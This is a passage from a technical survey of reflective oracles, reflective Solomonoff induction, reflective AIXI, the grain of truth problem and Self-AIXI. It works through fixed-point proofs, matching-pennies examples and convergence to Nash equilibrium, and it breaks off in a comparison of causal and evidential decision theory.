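Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing 1 exceeds 0.3. A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program refer to its own code in this way. The program prints 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If $q$ is the program's chance of printing 1 and $y$ is the chance that the oracle answers yes, then $q = 1 - y$.

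If $q$ were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never print 1, making $q$ zero. If $q$ were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no, making $q$ one. So $q$ must be exactly 0.3, where the oracle can randomize and must answer yes 70% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues work through the same example with a threshold of 0.5, where the oracle answers yes and no with equal probability.

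A more elaborate program might ask the oracle the same question a thousand times and do the opposite of the majority answer. Its chance of printing 1 is then a different function of $y$, but that function is still continuous and falls from 1 to 0 as $y$ rises from 0 to 1, so it equals 0.3 at some $y$.

### Why such an oracle exists

The general proof applies this reasoning to all queries at once. For the program above, $y$ must be 0 when $q$ is below 0.3 and 1 when $q$ is above it. A graph of $y$ against $q$ therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at $q = 0.3$, and the line $q = 1 - y$ passes through the gap. Letting the oracle randomize at $q = 0.3$ fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line must cross.

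Fallenstein and colleagues set up two infinite tables. One lists the chance of a yes for every query. The other lists, for every program, a number meant to be its chance of printing 1, and it counts each intermediate state of a running program as a program of its own. Given any pair of tables, simple rules determine which new pairs it permits:

- The new chance of a yes is 1 if the program's number is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
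- A program that has just halted gets the number 1 if it printed 1, and 0 if it printed 0.
- A program about to take an ordinary step gets the number of the state that follows.
- A program about to flip a coin or call the oracle gets the average of the numbers of its two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

A reflective oracle corresponds to a pair of tables that permits itself. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees such a fixed point if the pairs permitted by any starting pair form a non-empty, closed and convex set that depends on the starting pair in a suitably continuous way. Randomization makes this set convex. If the oracle could answer only yes or no, the permitted answers at a tie would be the two separate points 0 and 1, which do not form a convex set, and the theorem would not apply.

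Induction on the number of steps then shows that each program's number is at least its true chance of printing 1 and at most 1 minus its true chance of printing 0. For a program that always halts, these two bounds are equal.

### Filling in for programs that never stop

The limits differ for a program that may run forever. If a program alternates between two states, the rules require both states to have the same number, but it can be any number.

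Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. A reflective oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.8, but the definition allows any answer in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a single number from 0.5 to 0.8 such that the oracle answers yes for every threshold below it and no for every threshold above it. That number is the program's *completed* probability of printing 1. In effect, the oracle divides the 0.3 probability of never stopping between the two bits.

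Any program with access to the oracle can find the number by binary search. If the number is 0.6, the oracle answers yes for the threshold 0.5, no for 0.75, no for 0.625 and yes for 0.5625. Ten queries locate the number to within a thousandth. The search never runs the program in question, so it finishes even if that program would run forever.

These answers are also the binary digits of 0.6, which begin 0.1001. In their paper on Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues use this to turn the search into a program that prints a bit. The program flips a coin until it gets heads. If the first heads comes on the $n$th flip, it prints the $n$th digit. It halts with probability 1, and it prints 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 + …, which is exactly 0.6. So every program that may run forever has a substitute that halts and gives each bit at least as much probability as the original.

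### A class that contains its own best predictor

The natural hypotheses for Solomonoff to use were all computable probability measures, but these can't be listed mechanically, because no procedure can tell which programs define one. He settled for the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which can be listed, but their probabilities can sum to less than one and their mixture is not computable. Completion removes the need for this compromise. If we list all programs that use the oracle and complete each one, every entry is a proper probability measure whose predictions any program with the oracle can compute. This *reflective class* contains every computable measure, whichever reflective oracle we use.

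*Reflective Solomonoff induction* is prediction with a mixture over this class, and one way to run it is rejection sampling. The algorithm draws a hypothesis at random according to its prior weight, computes the probability that the hypothesis gives to the history so far, and keeps the hypothesis with that probability. If it rejects the hypothesis, it draws again. Once it keeps one, it samples the next bit from that hypothesis's prediction given the history.

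For example, let the only hypotheses be a fair coin and "always 1", with equal weights, and let the history be 111. The coin reproduces this history one time in eight and the other hypothesis reproduces it every time, so a draw that reproduces it is "always 1" with probability 8/9. The procedure therefore prints 1 with probability 17/18, which matches Bayes' rule. The procedure is itself a program that uses the oracle and halts with probability 1, so the mixture belongs to the class it mixes.

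The sampling requires weights that a program can compute and that sum to 1, and Solomonoff's $2^{-K}$ weights meet neither condition. Wyeth and colleagues handle them with a program $Q$ that refers to itself. Write $\bar Q$ for the completed version of $Q$. After a history $x$, $Q$ prints the bit $b$ with probability

$$\lambda_Q^O(b \mid x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \, \frac{\nu(xb)}{\bar{Q}(x)}$$

where $\nu$ runs over the reflective class. The program gets the denominator by asking the oracle about $Q$, without running $Q$, and it can approximate the whole sum from below. Completion can only raise a probability, so

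$$\bar{Q}(xb) = \bar{Q}(x)\,\bar{Q}(b \mid x) \;\geq\; \bar{Q}(x)\,\lambda_Q^O(b \mid x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(xb)$$

and $\bar Q$ dominates every member of the class, including itself.

An adversarial program can still query the oracle on whether the predictor's probability for a 1 is above 0.5 and print the opposite. But this source now belongs to the class, so with probability 1 the predictions converge to the source's true probabilities. Whenever the predictor gives a 1 more than 0.5, the source is certain to print 0, so the prediction is off by more than 0.5. Convergence allows this only finitely often, and the same holds for predictions below 0.5. From some point on the predictor gives exactly 0.5, and the source's output approaches a fair coin flip. The predictor then loses about one bit per step, but so would a predictor given the source's true probabilities. To beat this predictor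 as it beat ordinary ones, the adversary would need to detect an exact tie and always break it the same way, and a reflective oracle does not reveal ties.

### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes an algorithm that converges to one.

The algorithm puts all queries in a list. At stage $k$, it gives each of the first $k$ queries a provisional answer, which is a probability of yes rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It tests these answers in finite time by running the programs in those queries for $k$ steps. Whenever a program calls the oracle, the algorithm discards a small part of the probability to allow for the rounding, so it underestimates the probability of each output. If an underestimate already exceeds the threshold in a query,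 the provisional answer must be yes with probability 1, and a corresponding rule applies to no.

If the answers pass, the algorithm moves to stage $k+1$, where it adds a query and may adjust each old answer by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If no choice passes, it backtracks. It never exhausts all the choices, because some reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. Each stage offers only finitely many choices, so the algorithm backtracks to each stage only finitely many times. Every answer therefore converges, and the limit is a reflective oracle.

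Nobody can tell how close the algorithm is to converging. A wrong choice at the third stage might survive a billion more stages before the search has to undo it, so the algorithm is of very little use for getting a particular answer.

This oracle is useful for theory because with it every member of the reflective class, including the best predictor, is limit computable, the standard Leike and Hutter set for ideal agents. Ordinary Solomonoff predictions meet the same standard, so by this measure the ability to predict one's equals requires no extra computational power.

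The result also explains how the oracle can be so informative without solving the halting problem. Leike and colleagues show that if a program could decide halting with this oracle's help, it could compute the oracle's answer to a query about the program itself, with no randomness left, and then do the opposite, which would bring back the original contradiction.

An oracle can guarantee answers in finite time only if we require less of it. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes an explicitly computable variant that answers correctly only about programs that run for a short enough time. The post suggests that this variant could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, but does not construct one.

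### Learning a rule that covers only some of the bits

In the previous section, the joint mixture could fail to learn that every second bit copies the one before, because it had no hypothesis for that rule alone. The reflective class contains a hypothesis that uses the rule to predict the copied bits and the reflective predictor's own probabilities to predict the others. On those other bits, the hypothesis and the predictor do equally well by construction, so only the copied bits affect the comparison between them.

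Kusum builds the theory of partial rules on this hypothesis. The ordinary class does not contain the hypothesis's counterpart, but the reflective class contains the hypothesis as a program, so the predictor dominates it. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most $K + C$ bits, where $K$ is the length of the rule's description and $C$ does not depend on the rule.

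The rules may also be vague. Suppose a rule gives, for each history, an interval that must contain the true probability of a 1. "The next bit copies the last one" is an interval of zero width, and "no opinion" is the interval from 0 to 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's probability to the interval at time $t$, or zero if it lies inside. If the true source respects the rule, then whatever else the source does,

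$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \;\leq\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,(K + C)$$

With $K + C = 100$, the squared errors sum to at most about 35 on average, and the expected number of times that the predictor misses the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, over all time. Kusum proves a similar bound for rules about the next $m$ bits together, larger by a factor of roughly $m$. (Such rules are a simple case of the incomplete models that infra-Bayesianism uses, which a later section covers.)

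This bound grows linearly with the length of the rule, while Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for the ordinary predictor grows exponentially. It also covers rules that involve chance, a case that remains open for the ordinary normalized predictor. For a deterministic rule, the log-loss bound implies that the unsquared errors on the selected bits sum to at most about $0.69(K + C)$. AIXI's separate mixture has this kind of guarantee, but the ordinary joint predictor does not.

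The log-loss bound holds on every sequence, which matters for agents that predict their own actions. Suppose a history alternates between actions and percepts, and the rule is a computable environment, which assigns probabilities to the percepts but not to the actions. The bound then implies that, on any action sequence, the reflective predictor gives the percepts at least $2^{-(K+C)}$ times the probability that the environment gives them. Joint AIXI lost this kind of dominance when it began to predict its own actions. The reflective predictor has it without a separate mixture in which actions are inputs.

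### Calibrated on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of about 70% happen about 70% of the time. Any Bayesian predictor assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, but this doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated when its beliefs are wrong. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, regardless of how the sequence is generated.

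The proof compares the predictor with a slightly corrected copy of itself. Suppose the predictor repeatedly assigns probability 0.7 to the next bit being 1, but only half of those bits are 1s. A copy that assigns 0.595 in those cases and otherwise agrees with the predictor gains about a tenth of a bit per case on average, or roughly 100 bits over a thousand cases. A program can compute the copy from the predictor's forecasts, so the copy belongs to the reflective class and its total gain has a fixed limit, which means the bias cannot last.

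The theorem averages over forecasts in a range, with weights that fade gradually towards the edges of the range, and it applies only if the weights add up to infinity. The gradual edges are essential. An adversary with enough computing power to know each forecast exactly could supply a 0 whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and a 1 otherwise. With sharp edges, the forecasts just above 0.5 could then look badly wrong, and so could those just below. Under gradual weights they average out, and the theorem implies that forecasts in any range away from 0.5 eventually become rare. Being calibrated on such a sequence means little more than hovering around one half. (Logical inductors have related properties, which belong to a later section.)

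Kusum leaves open how much the predictor's forecasts reveal about its class. Everything a program can compute from the forecasts belongs to the class, but dominance does not guarantee in general that a program can compute every member of the class from the forecasts alone, without the oracle. Two predictors can give every string nearly the same probability while one encodes information that the other lacks.

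Kusum constructs one predictor for which the converse holds. It encodes the whole class in forecasts that have little effect on its total loss. For each hypothesis and each history, Kusum reserves a string of 1s followed by a single 0, and sets the forecast after that string to $1/3 + p/3$, where $p$ is what the hypothesis predicts after the history. Any sequence has at most one first 0, so at most one forecast along it is altered, which adds less than two bits to the total loss. It is unknown whether the standard reflective predictor has this property, or whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it.

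### What the oracle decides arbitrarily

More than one oracle satisfies the definition. Any completion of a program that never halts is consistent, and Wyeth and colleagues show that one can choose the completion first and then find a reflective oracle that agrees with it. Every probability measure, computable or not, therefore belongs to the reflective class of some oracle. One could also choose an oracle whose completion of a looping program prints the solution to the halting problem. That oracle would decide halting for ordinary programs, though by the argument above it could not be limit computable. It is not known whether any uncomputable measure belongs to every reflective class.

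This makes the fourth failure on the list, dependence on the prior, somewhat worse. In Solomonoff induction, a ten-bit program that prints nothing and never stops takes up its share of the prior but predicts nothing. In the reflective version, the same program has a prior weight of about 1/1024, and the oracle determines what it predicts. A predictor loses only a few bits before the data outweigh such a hypothesis. But an agent may never try a harmless action because a looping program happens to predict that disaster will follow, and then it never sees the evidence against that prediction.

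Reflective oracles do not solve the third failure, logical uncertainty. A reflective predictor never has to estimate how likely another program is to print a given output, because it can get the probability from the oracle. In their paper on Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world, and that real systems predicting one another will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

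## Reflective AIXI and the grain of truth problem

The reflective predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, so an agent that plans with it should be able to include other agents of the same kind among its hypotheses. Game theorists had wanted players like this since 1993, for reasons unrelated to AIXI.

### Players who learn about one another

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Game theory often predicts that rational players will play one, but this leaves open how they would reach it. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gave an answer for games that the same players repeat forever.

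Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The players see one another's moves and know their own payoffs, but they need not know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational. If each prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use (the *grain of truth* condition), then every player's predictions converge to the truth by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. Players who respond optimally to nearly correct predictions are nearly in equilibrium. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$, play from some time on closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies.

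The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a small class of strategies that meets the condition. In each round, defecting earns a player a higher reward whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains, for every $t$, the strategy "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the version that never defects first. A player who expects one of these strategies wants to cooperate until shortly before the other is likely to defect. After any defection, the player has no reason to cooperate again. The best response to any prior over the class is therefore also in the class.

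Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the class destroys this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so a player who has defected may now want to cooperate once more to see whether the opponent forgives, but no strategy in the class defects first and cooperates later.

### Why the premise looked out of reach

The same thing happens to most classes. In *matching pennies*, two players each put down a coin, and the matcher wins if the coins show the same side, while the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other is flipping a biased coin and starts with a uniform prior over the bias. After seeing six heads and four tails from the mismatcher, the matcher predicts heads with probability 7/12 and therefore plays heads for certain. But someone who plays heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain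 in others is not flipping a biased coin. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses a version of this example to show how players who learn about each other end up using strategies that their opponents' beliefs exclude.

One could add the matcher's counting rule to the mismatcher's hypotheses. The mismatcher's best response would then take the count into account, and the matcher has not considered that strategy. Adding it to the matcher's hypotheses changes the matcher's best response, and so on without end. Starting with all computable strategies does not stop the regress, because the best response to a mixture of them is in general not computable. The class of all strategies is closed under best responses, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

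Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, formalized this difficulty as a theorem. In many repeated games, if the players optimize and their beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized the result by showing that three conditions on a class of strategies conflict: the players can learn to predict the strategies in the class, the class contains good responses to their beliefs, and the class is diverse.

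Wyeth and colleagues divide diversity into two parts. The first is that simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, must produce a strategy that is also in the class. The second, *purity*, is that for every randomizing strategy, the class must also contain a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.

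Foster and Young allow any beliefs and instead vary the payoffs of a game like matching pennies by small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins. Each player learns only its own payoffs. An opponent who correctly predicted a certain move would exploit it, so both players can predict well only if both randomize. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only when its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. If past play leads a player to expect heads with probability 0.127, its payoffs must make the two actions equally good at exactly that probability, and the chance of drawing such payoffs is zero. There are only countably many histories, so the chance that the two actions are equally good after any of them is also zero.

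This simple version covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players with any discount factor below 1. For almost all payoffs, some player never learns to predict, and play never comes close to equilibrium.

Some economists have since looked for a weaker premise. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that, for convergence, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. This requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. Researchers working on reflective oracles keep the original premise and look for a large class that satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues say it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class of this kind.

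### Building the agent

Fallenstein and colleagues defined *reflective AIXI* in their 2015 paper on Solomonoff induction. Reflective AIXI is constructed like AIXI, except that every program may call the same reflective oracle.

Each hypothesis is an environment, a program that receives the history, the latest action and any bits of the next percept it has already printed, then prints the next bit. If the program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability so that the total is one. Actions remain inputs, as in AIXI. An environment can contain other players, and their strategies can call the oracle too.

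The agent's beliefs are a mixture of all these environments. The completed mixture belongs to the class and dominates every member of it, by the same argument as for sequences.

To plan, the agent alternates between averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions, as AIXI does. It can compute the mixture's probabilities to any accuracy, so it can evaluate every plan up to a given number of steps ahead. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 50 steps contribute at most about half a percent of the maximum possible total. A program with the oracle can therefore approximate the value of each action to any accuracy.

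That still leaves ties, which were one of the obstacles to computing AIXI's choices. The reflective agent gets past them with one more query. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of its two actions after the current history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program $T$ that prints 1 with probability

$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

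and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. It takes $\alpha$ if the answer is yes and $\beta$ if it is no. If $\alpha$ is better by even a billionth, the probability exceeds 1/2 and the oracle must answer yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but then either action is optimal. An agent with more than two actions compares each one with the best so far.

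The agent's exactly optimal policy is therefore a program that uses the oracle, so other agents of the same kind include a world containing this agent among their hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues stated this result without proof, and Leike and colleagues proved it in 2016. Some optimal policies never randomize, but a program with the oracle typically cannot compute them.

Some reflective oracle is limit computable, so this agent's action probabilities are too. Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody has proved the same for exact AIXI. When two actions tie, approximations to the reflective agent converge to a probability for each action, but approximations to AIXI may never converge.

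### Two reflective agents play matching pennies

Suppose first that two agents know the game and each other's programs. If each tried to run the other's program, neither would finish, because the first would be simulating the second simulating the first, and so on. Each can instead query the oracle about the other's program.

Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability $p$, the mismatcher plays heads with probability $q$, and a win is worth 1. In a single round, heads is worth $q$ to the matcher and tails $1-q$. The formula above gives $\frac{1}{2}(q - (1-q) + 1) = q$, so the matcher in effect asks the oracle whether $q$ is greater than 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes. For the mismatcher, heads is worth $1-p$ and tails $p$, so it asks whether $1-p$ is greater than 1/2.

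If $q$ were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads. The mismatcher would then always play tails, making $q$ zero. If $q$ were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails and the mismatcher would always play heads, making $q$ one. So $q$ is 1/2. If $p$ were above 1/2, the mismatcher would always play tails, and if $p$ were below 1/2, it would always play heads. Both contradict $q = 1/2$, so $p$ is also 1/2. Every reflective oracle therefore has to answer yes to each of these two queries with probability 1/2.

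The odds need not be even. Suppose a match on heads is worth three times as much to the matcher as a match on tails, while the mismatcher's payoffs stay the same. The matcher is now indifferent when $q$ is 1/4, and the same reasoning shows that the mismatcher must play heads exactly a quarter of the time, even though nothing in its own payoffs favours that number. Textbook game theory has some trouble explaining why an indifferent player would randomize at exactly the odds that keep the opponent indifferent. Here the player follows the oracle's answer, which must be random with those odds because no others are consistent.

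*New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor worked, presents this as a foundation for game theory in which players have no special status. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment.

Leike and colleagues generalize the example to any number of agents and any game that a program with the oracle can run. Each agent's program builds its environment from the game and the other agents' programs, then computes its optimal policy there. The programs refer to one another circularly, but every step halts because the oracle answers questions that would otherwise require simulation. The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium, and each is also optimal after moves that never occur in play.

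### Learning the other player's strategy

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game but not one another's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues construct a single strategy, $\zeta$, that dominates every strategy computable with the oracle, using the same self-referential trick that produced the dominant predictor. Each player predicts every opponent with $\zeta$ and plays an optimal response. This response is computable with the oracle, so $\zeta$ dominates it, and everyone's beliefs contain a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that play in any computable repeated game will, with probability 1, come to resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

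The 2016 paper already claimed this as an immediate consequence of its results. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, it did not explicitly construct the class of strategies or prove that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. It also wrongly stated that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

Matching pennies shows why learners who never set out to randomize end up doing so. Suppose the players care only about the current round and their predictions have become accurate. If the matcher expected heads with a probability above 1/2, it would play heads for certain. The mismatcher would predict this and play tails for certain, so the matcher's prediction would be badly wrong. A prediction below 1/2 fails in the same way. Both players' predictions must therefore eventually be exactly 1/2.

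Foster and Young's argument gives such a coincidence a probability of zero. This does not contradict the result of Wyeth and colleagues, who consider only computable payoffs. A number drawn from a continuous distribution is computable with probability zero, so the games in which these players learn are all among the exceptions to Foster and Young's "almost all". Wyeth and colleagues also explain how exact ties can arise. The players' mixture includes programs that sometimes fail to halt, and the way the oracle completes them can shift the predictions enough to make two values exactly equal. This answers the objection logically, but it is weaker as an account of real players, because their indifference would depend on an exact value that nothing in their own reasoning produces.

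The class escapes Nachbar's theorem because it meets all of his conditions except purity. Wyeth and colleagues list all programs $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ and define a strategy that, in round $t$, asks the oracle whether $T_t$ is more likely to play 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some $T_t$, and in round $t$ it takes an action that the new strategy never takes. So the class contains a randomizing strategy with no deterministic counterpart. With a reflective oracle, game theorists' common assumption that an indifferent player could just as well stick to one action can fail, because a program cannot determine when it is indifferent.

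### When the game itself is unknown

AIXI is not given the rules of a game, so Leike and colleagues consider agents that don't know other players exist. These agents still have a grain of truth, because the game and the other players together form an environment in the class of environments they consider. Each agent learns to predict what will happen if it keeps following its current policy, but the agents may not converge to an equilibrium.

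Their counterexample also uses repeated matching pennies. The matcher plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. The matcher could win every round by always playing heads, and the mismatcher could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a very high probability to environments in which any departure from its current policy leads to zero reward forever. So neither tries anything else or sees evidence against this belief. Both agents are Bayes-optimal and predict their actual percepts correctly.

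If the mismatcher knew the rules, it would not stay in this trap, because it would know that flipping a coin wins half the time against any opponent, which is better than one round in three. When it does not know the rules, nothing in the mixture rules out the outcome it fears.

*Thompson sampling* restores convergence by making the agent less cautious. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*, then updates on what it has seen and draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discounted future remains. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t = 0.05$, that is about 300 steps. The theory requires $\varepsilon_t$ to shrink towards zero, so the agent follows each policy for longer and longer.

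Suppose an agent assigns 99.9% probability to an environment that punishes any change and 0.1% to the true one. A Bayes-optimal agent may never make the change, but a Thompson sampler acts on the true hypothesis about once in a thousand draws. The first time it does, it is not punished, and the false hypothesis loses its probability.

Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from the current history goes to zero. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent has this property and uses a policy computable with the oracle, the probability that each is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response converges to 1. The agents therefore approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium without being told the rules, the number of players or whether other players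 exist.

This is a weaker kind of convergence than Kalai and Lehrer's. The probability of a bad response goes to zero, but the theorem does not guarantee that bad responses ever stop altogether. The agents also do not learn how others would react to moves that nobody makes. An agent that tries something and permanently loses all future reward still counts as optimal by this standard from then on, because no policy could do better from that point. Thompson sampling corrects a false belief that an action is disastrous by sometimes trying the action, but some of the actions it tries will in fact be disastrous.

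### What the 2025 paper adds for games in general

Wyeth and colleagues state their result for arbitrary computable extensive-form games, in which players make a sequence of moves. The games may include chance events and information hidden from some players. They can be cooperative, competitive or mixed, and they need not repeat. One set of limit-computable Thompson sampling strategies works for all of them, so the designer can fix the strategies before anyone chooses the game.

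For known games, the paper shows that the grain of truth property holds in every computable multi-player game, but its theorem that Bayes-optimal players converge to equilibrium applies only to repeated games in which every player sees the others' actions. For unknown games, and for games that never return to the same situation, the convergence theorem requires Thompson sampling or another asymptotically optimal policy.

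Wyeth and colleagues address the technical problem of players with different action sets by using one *typed* oracle, which treats actions and percepts as different kinds of symbol and completes a program's probabilities over the right kind. Giving each player its own oracle would not work well, because the oracles would have to answer consistently about one another. Typing also lets the oracle complete both strategies and environments, so a game with its players inside it is an ordinary member of the class.

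Thompson sampling, like the rejection sampling described earlier, cannot use Solomonoff's $2^{-K}$ weights as its prior, because they sum to less than 1 and the agent would sometimes fail to draw an environment. Completing each weight separately might not help, because the completed weights need not sum to 1 either. The Bayes-optimal agent can use these weights, but the version of Thompson sampling covered by the proof needs a different prior.

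### What the shared oracle decides

All of these agents use the same oracle. This matters little in matching pennies, because every reflective oracle gives the same answer. But suppose both players win when their coins match. Each then plays heads if the other's probability of heads is above 1/2, and there are three equilibria: both always play heads, both always play tails, or both play each side half the time. A reflective oracle exists for each equilibrium, so the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

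If the two agents have different oracles, one describing a world where both play heads and the other a world where both play tails, their choices will never match. Learners could recover in this simple case, because "always tails" is computable and so belongs to every reflective class. In general, however, a strategy computed with one oracle may lie outside another oracle's class, and then a grain of truth is not guaranteed.

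Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for real players. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption also weakens the explanation of equilibrium. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. For agents that know each other's programs, the oracle already contains much of the equilibrium. The result for learners explains more, because their beliefs initially cover every strategy in the class, but they still rely on the oracle to coordinate how they break ties.

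Agents that reach an equilibrium do not necessarily do well. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields more reward whatever the other player does, so a reflective agent defects even against an exact copy of itself. It reasons by causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about and treats the other player's choice as fixed. In the repeated game, permanent defection and lasting cooperation between patient players who punish defection are both equilibria, and the convergence theorems give no reason to expect cooperation rather than defection.

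Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Its learning problem is realizable even when the environment contains agents as powerful as itself, which repairs the first of AIXI's four failures. They regard its unlimited computation as its main limitation, and a serious one, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program. An agent that can already get every answer it needs from the oracle has no use for a faster processor. Limit computability is only a partial remedy, because two approximations stopped at different stages can have different provisional oracles and may fail to predict each other correctly, like the players with mismatched coins.

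Reflective AIXI also keeps AIXI's boundary between agent and environment. It can predict a damaged copy of itself in the next room, because that copy is part of its environment. But it still takes a maximum over its own future actions, so it would go back into the radioactive room as readily as AIXI.

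## Agents that predict themselves: Self-AIXI and its embedded successors

Reflective AIXI goes back into the radioactive room because it treats all its future actions as free choices. Self-AIXI and several agents that followed it instead choose only their present action and predict their later ones from their record, including past accidents. They can learn to stay out of the room, but they can also distrust themselves for no good reason and never find out they were wrong.

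### One mixture for the world and one for oneself

Catt and colleagues introduced *Self-AIXI* in 2023. According to Wyeth, they meant it as a theoretical model of policy distillation, not as a theory of embedded agency, and he thinks it makes little sense as one. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero use policy distillation. MuZero searches some moves ahead, then trains a neural network to predict the move the search chose. The next search starts from the network's better guesses, so its choices improve again.

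Self-AIXI replaces the network with a Bayesian mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which predicts the agent's own actions. A separate mixture $\xi$ over environments predicts percepts. The agent's actions change only the weights in $\zeta$, and its percepts change only the weights in $\xi$. After a history $h$, it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid h a)\,\big[\,r(e) + \gamma\, V(hae)\,\big]$$

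Here $r(e)$ is the reward in the percept $e$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $V(hae)$ is the discounted reward that the agent expects after $hae$ if the world behaves as $\xi$ predicts and the agent behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula maximizes over the action at every future step, but Self-AIXI's maximizes only over the present action. Self-AIXI still takes distant rewards into account, because $V$ includes them.

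For example, suppose a room contains a lever that gives a reward of 1. At the door, the agent can enter or leave with a reward of 0.4. It begins by predicting its own actions as coin flips, so entering is worth 0.5 and it enters. Inside, pulling the lever is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so it pulls. After several such days, $\zeta$ predicts that the agent will enter and pull. One day the agent starts at home, where staying in gives a reward of 0.7. Walking to the door would have been worth 0.45 under the coin-flip predictions, but it is now worth nearly 1, so the agent sets out on a three-step plan without ever having searched three steps ahead.

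Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under assumptions including that the class of policies in $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. This is the grain of truth problem again, with the agent itself in place of the opponent. They gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective oracles make it easy to find one, and Wyeth and colleagues give the construction. A program with the oracle can estimate $Q$ to any accuracy and break ties with the same query as reflective AIXI. The agent's policy is therefore a program that uses the oracle, and a mixture over all such programs contains it.

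The other important assumption concerns actions that the agent never takes. It has proved much harder to justify.

### What an action causes and what it reveals

In Self-AIXI, an agent's action is evidence about the agent itself but not about the world. Under a joint mixture like joint AIXI's, it can be evidence about both. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should use that evidence when it chooses.

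*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. The agent imagines setting the action from outside and keeps its beliefs about everything the action does not affect. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. The two theories usually agree, but they can differ when something is correlated with the action but not caused by it.

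The standard example is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself and neither sees the other's move before choosing. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A causal agent assigns some probability $q$ to the twin cooperating and holds it fixed while comparing its own moves. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$. Defecting is better for every $q$, so both twins defect and each get 1.

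An evidential agent considers the probability $p$ that the twin makes the same move as it does:

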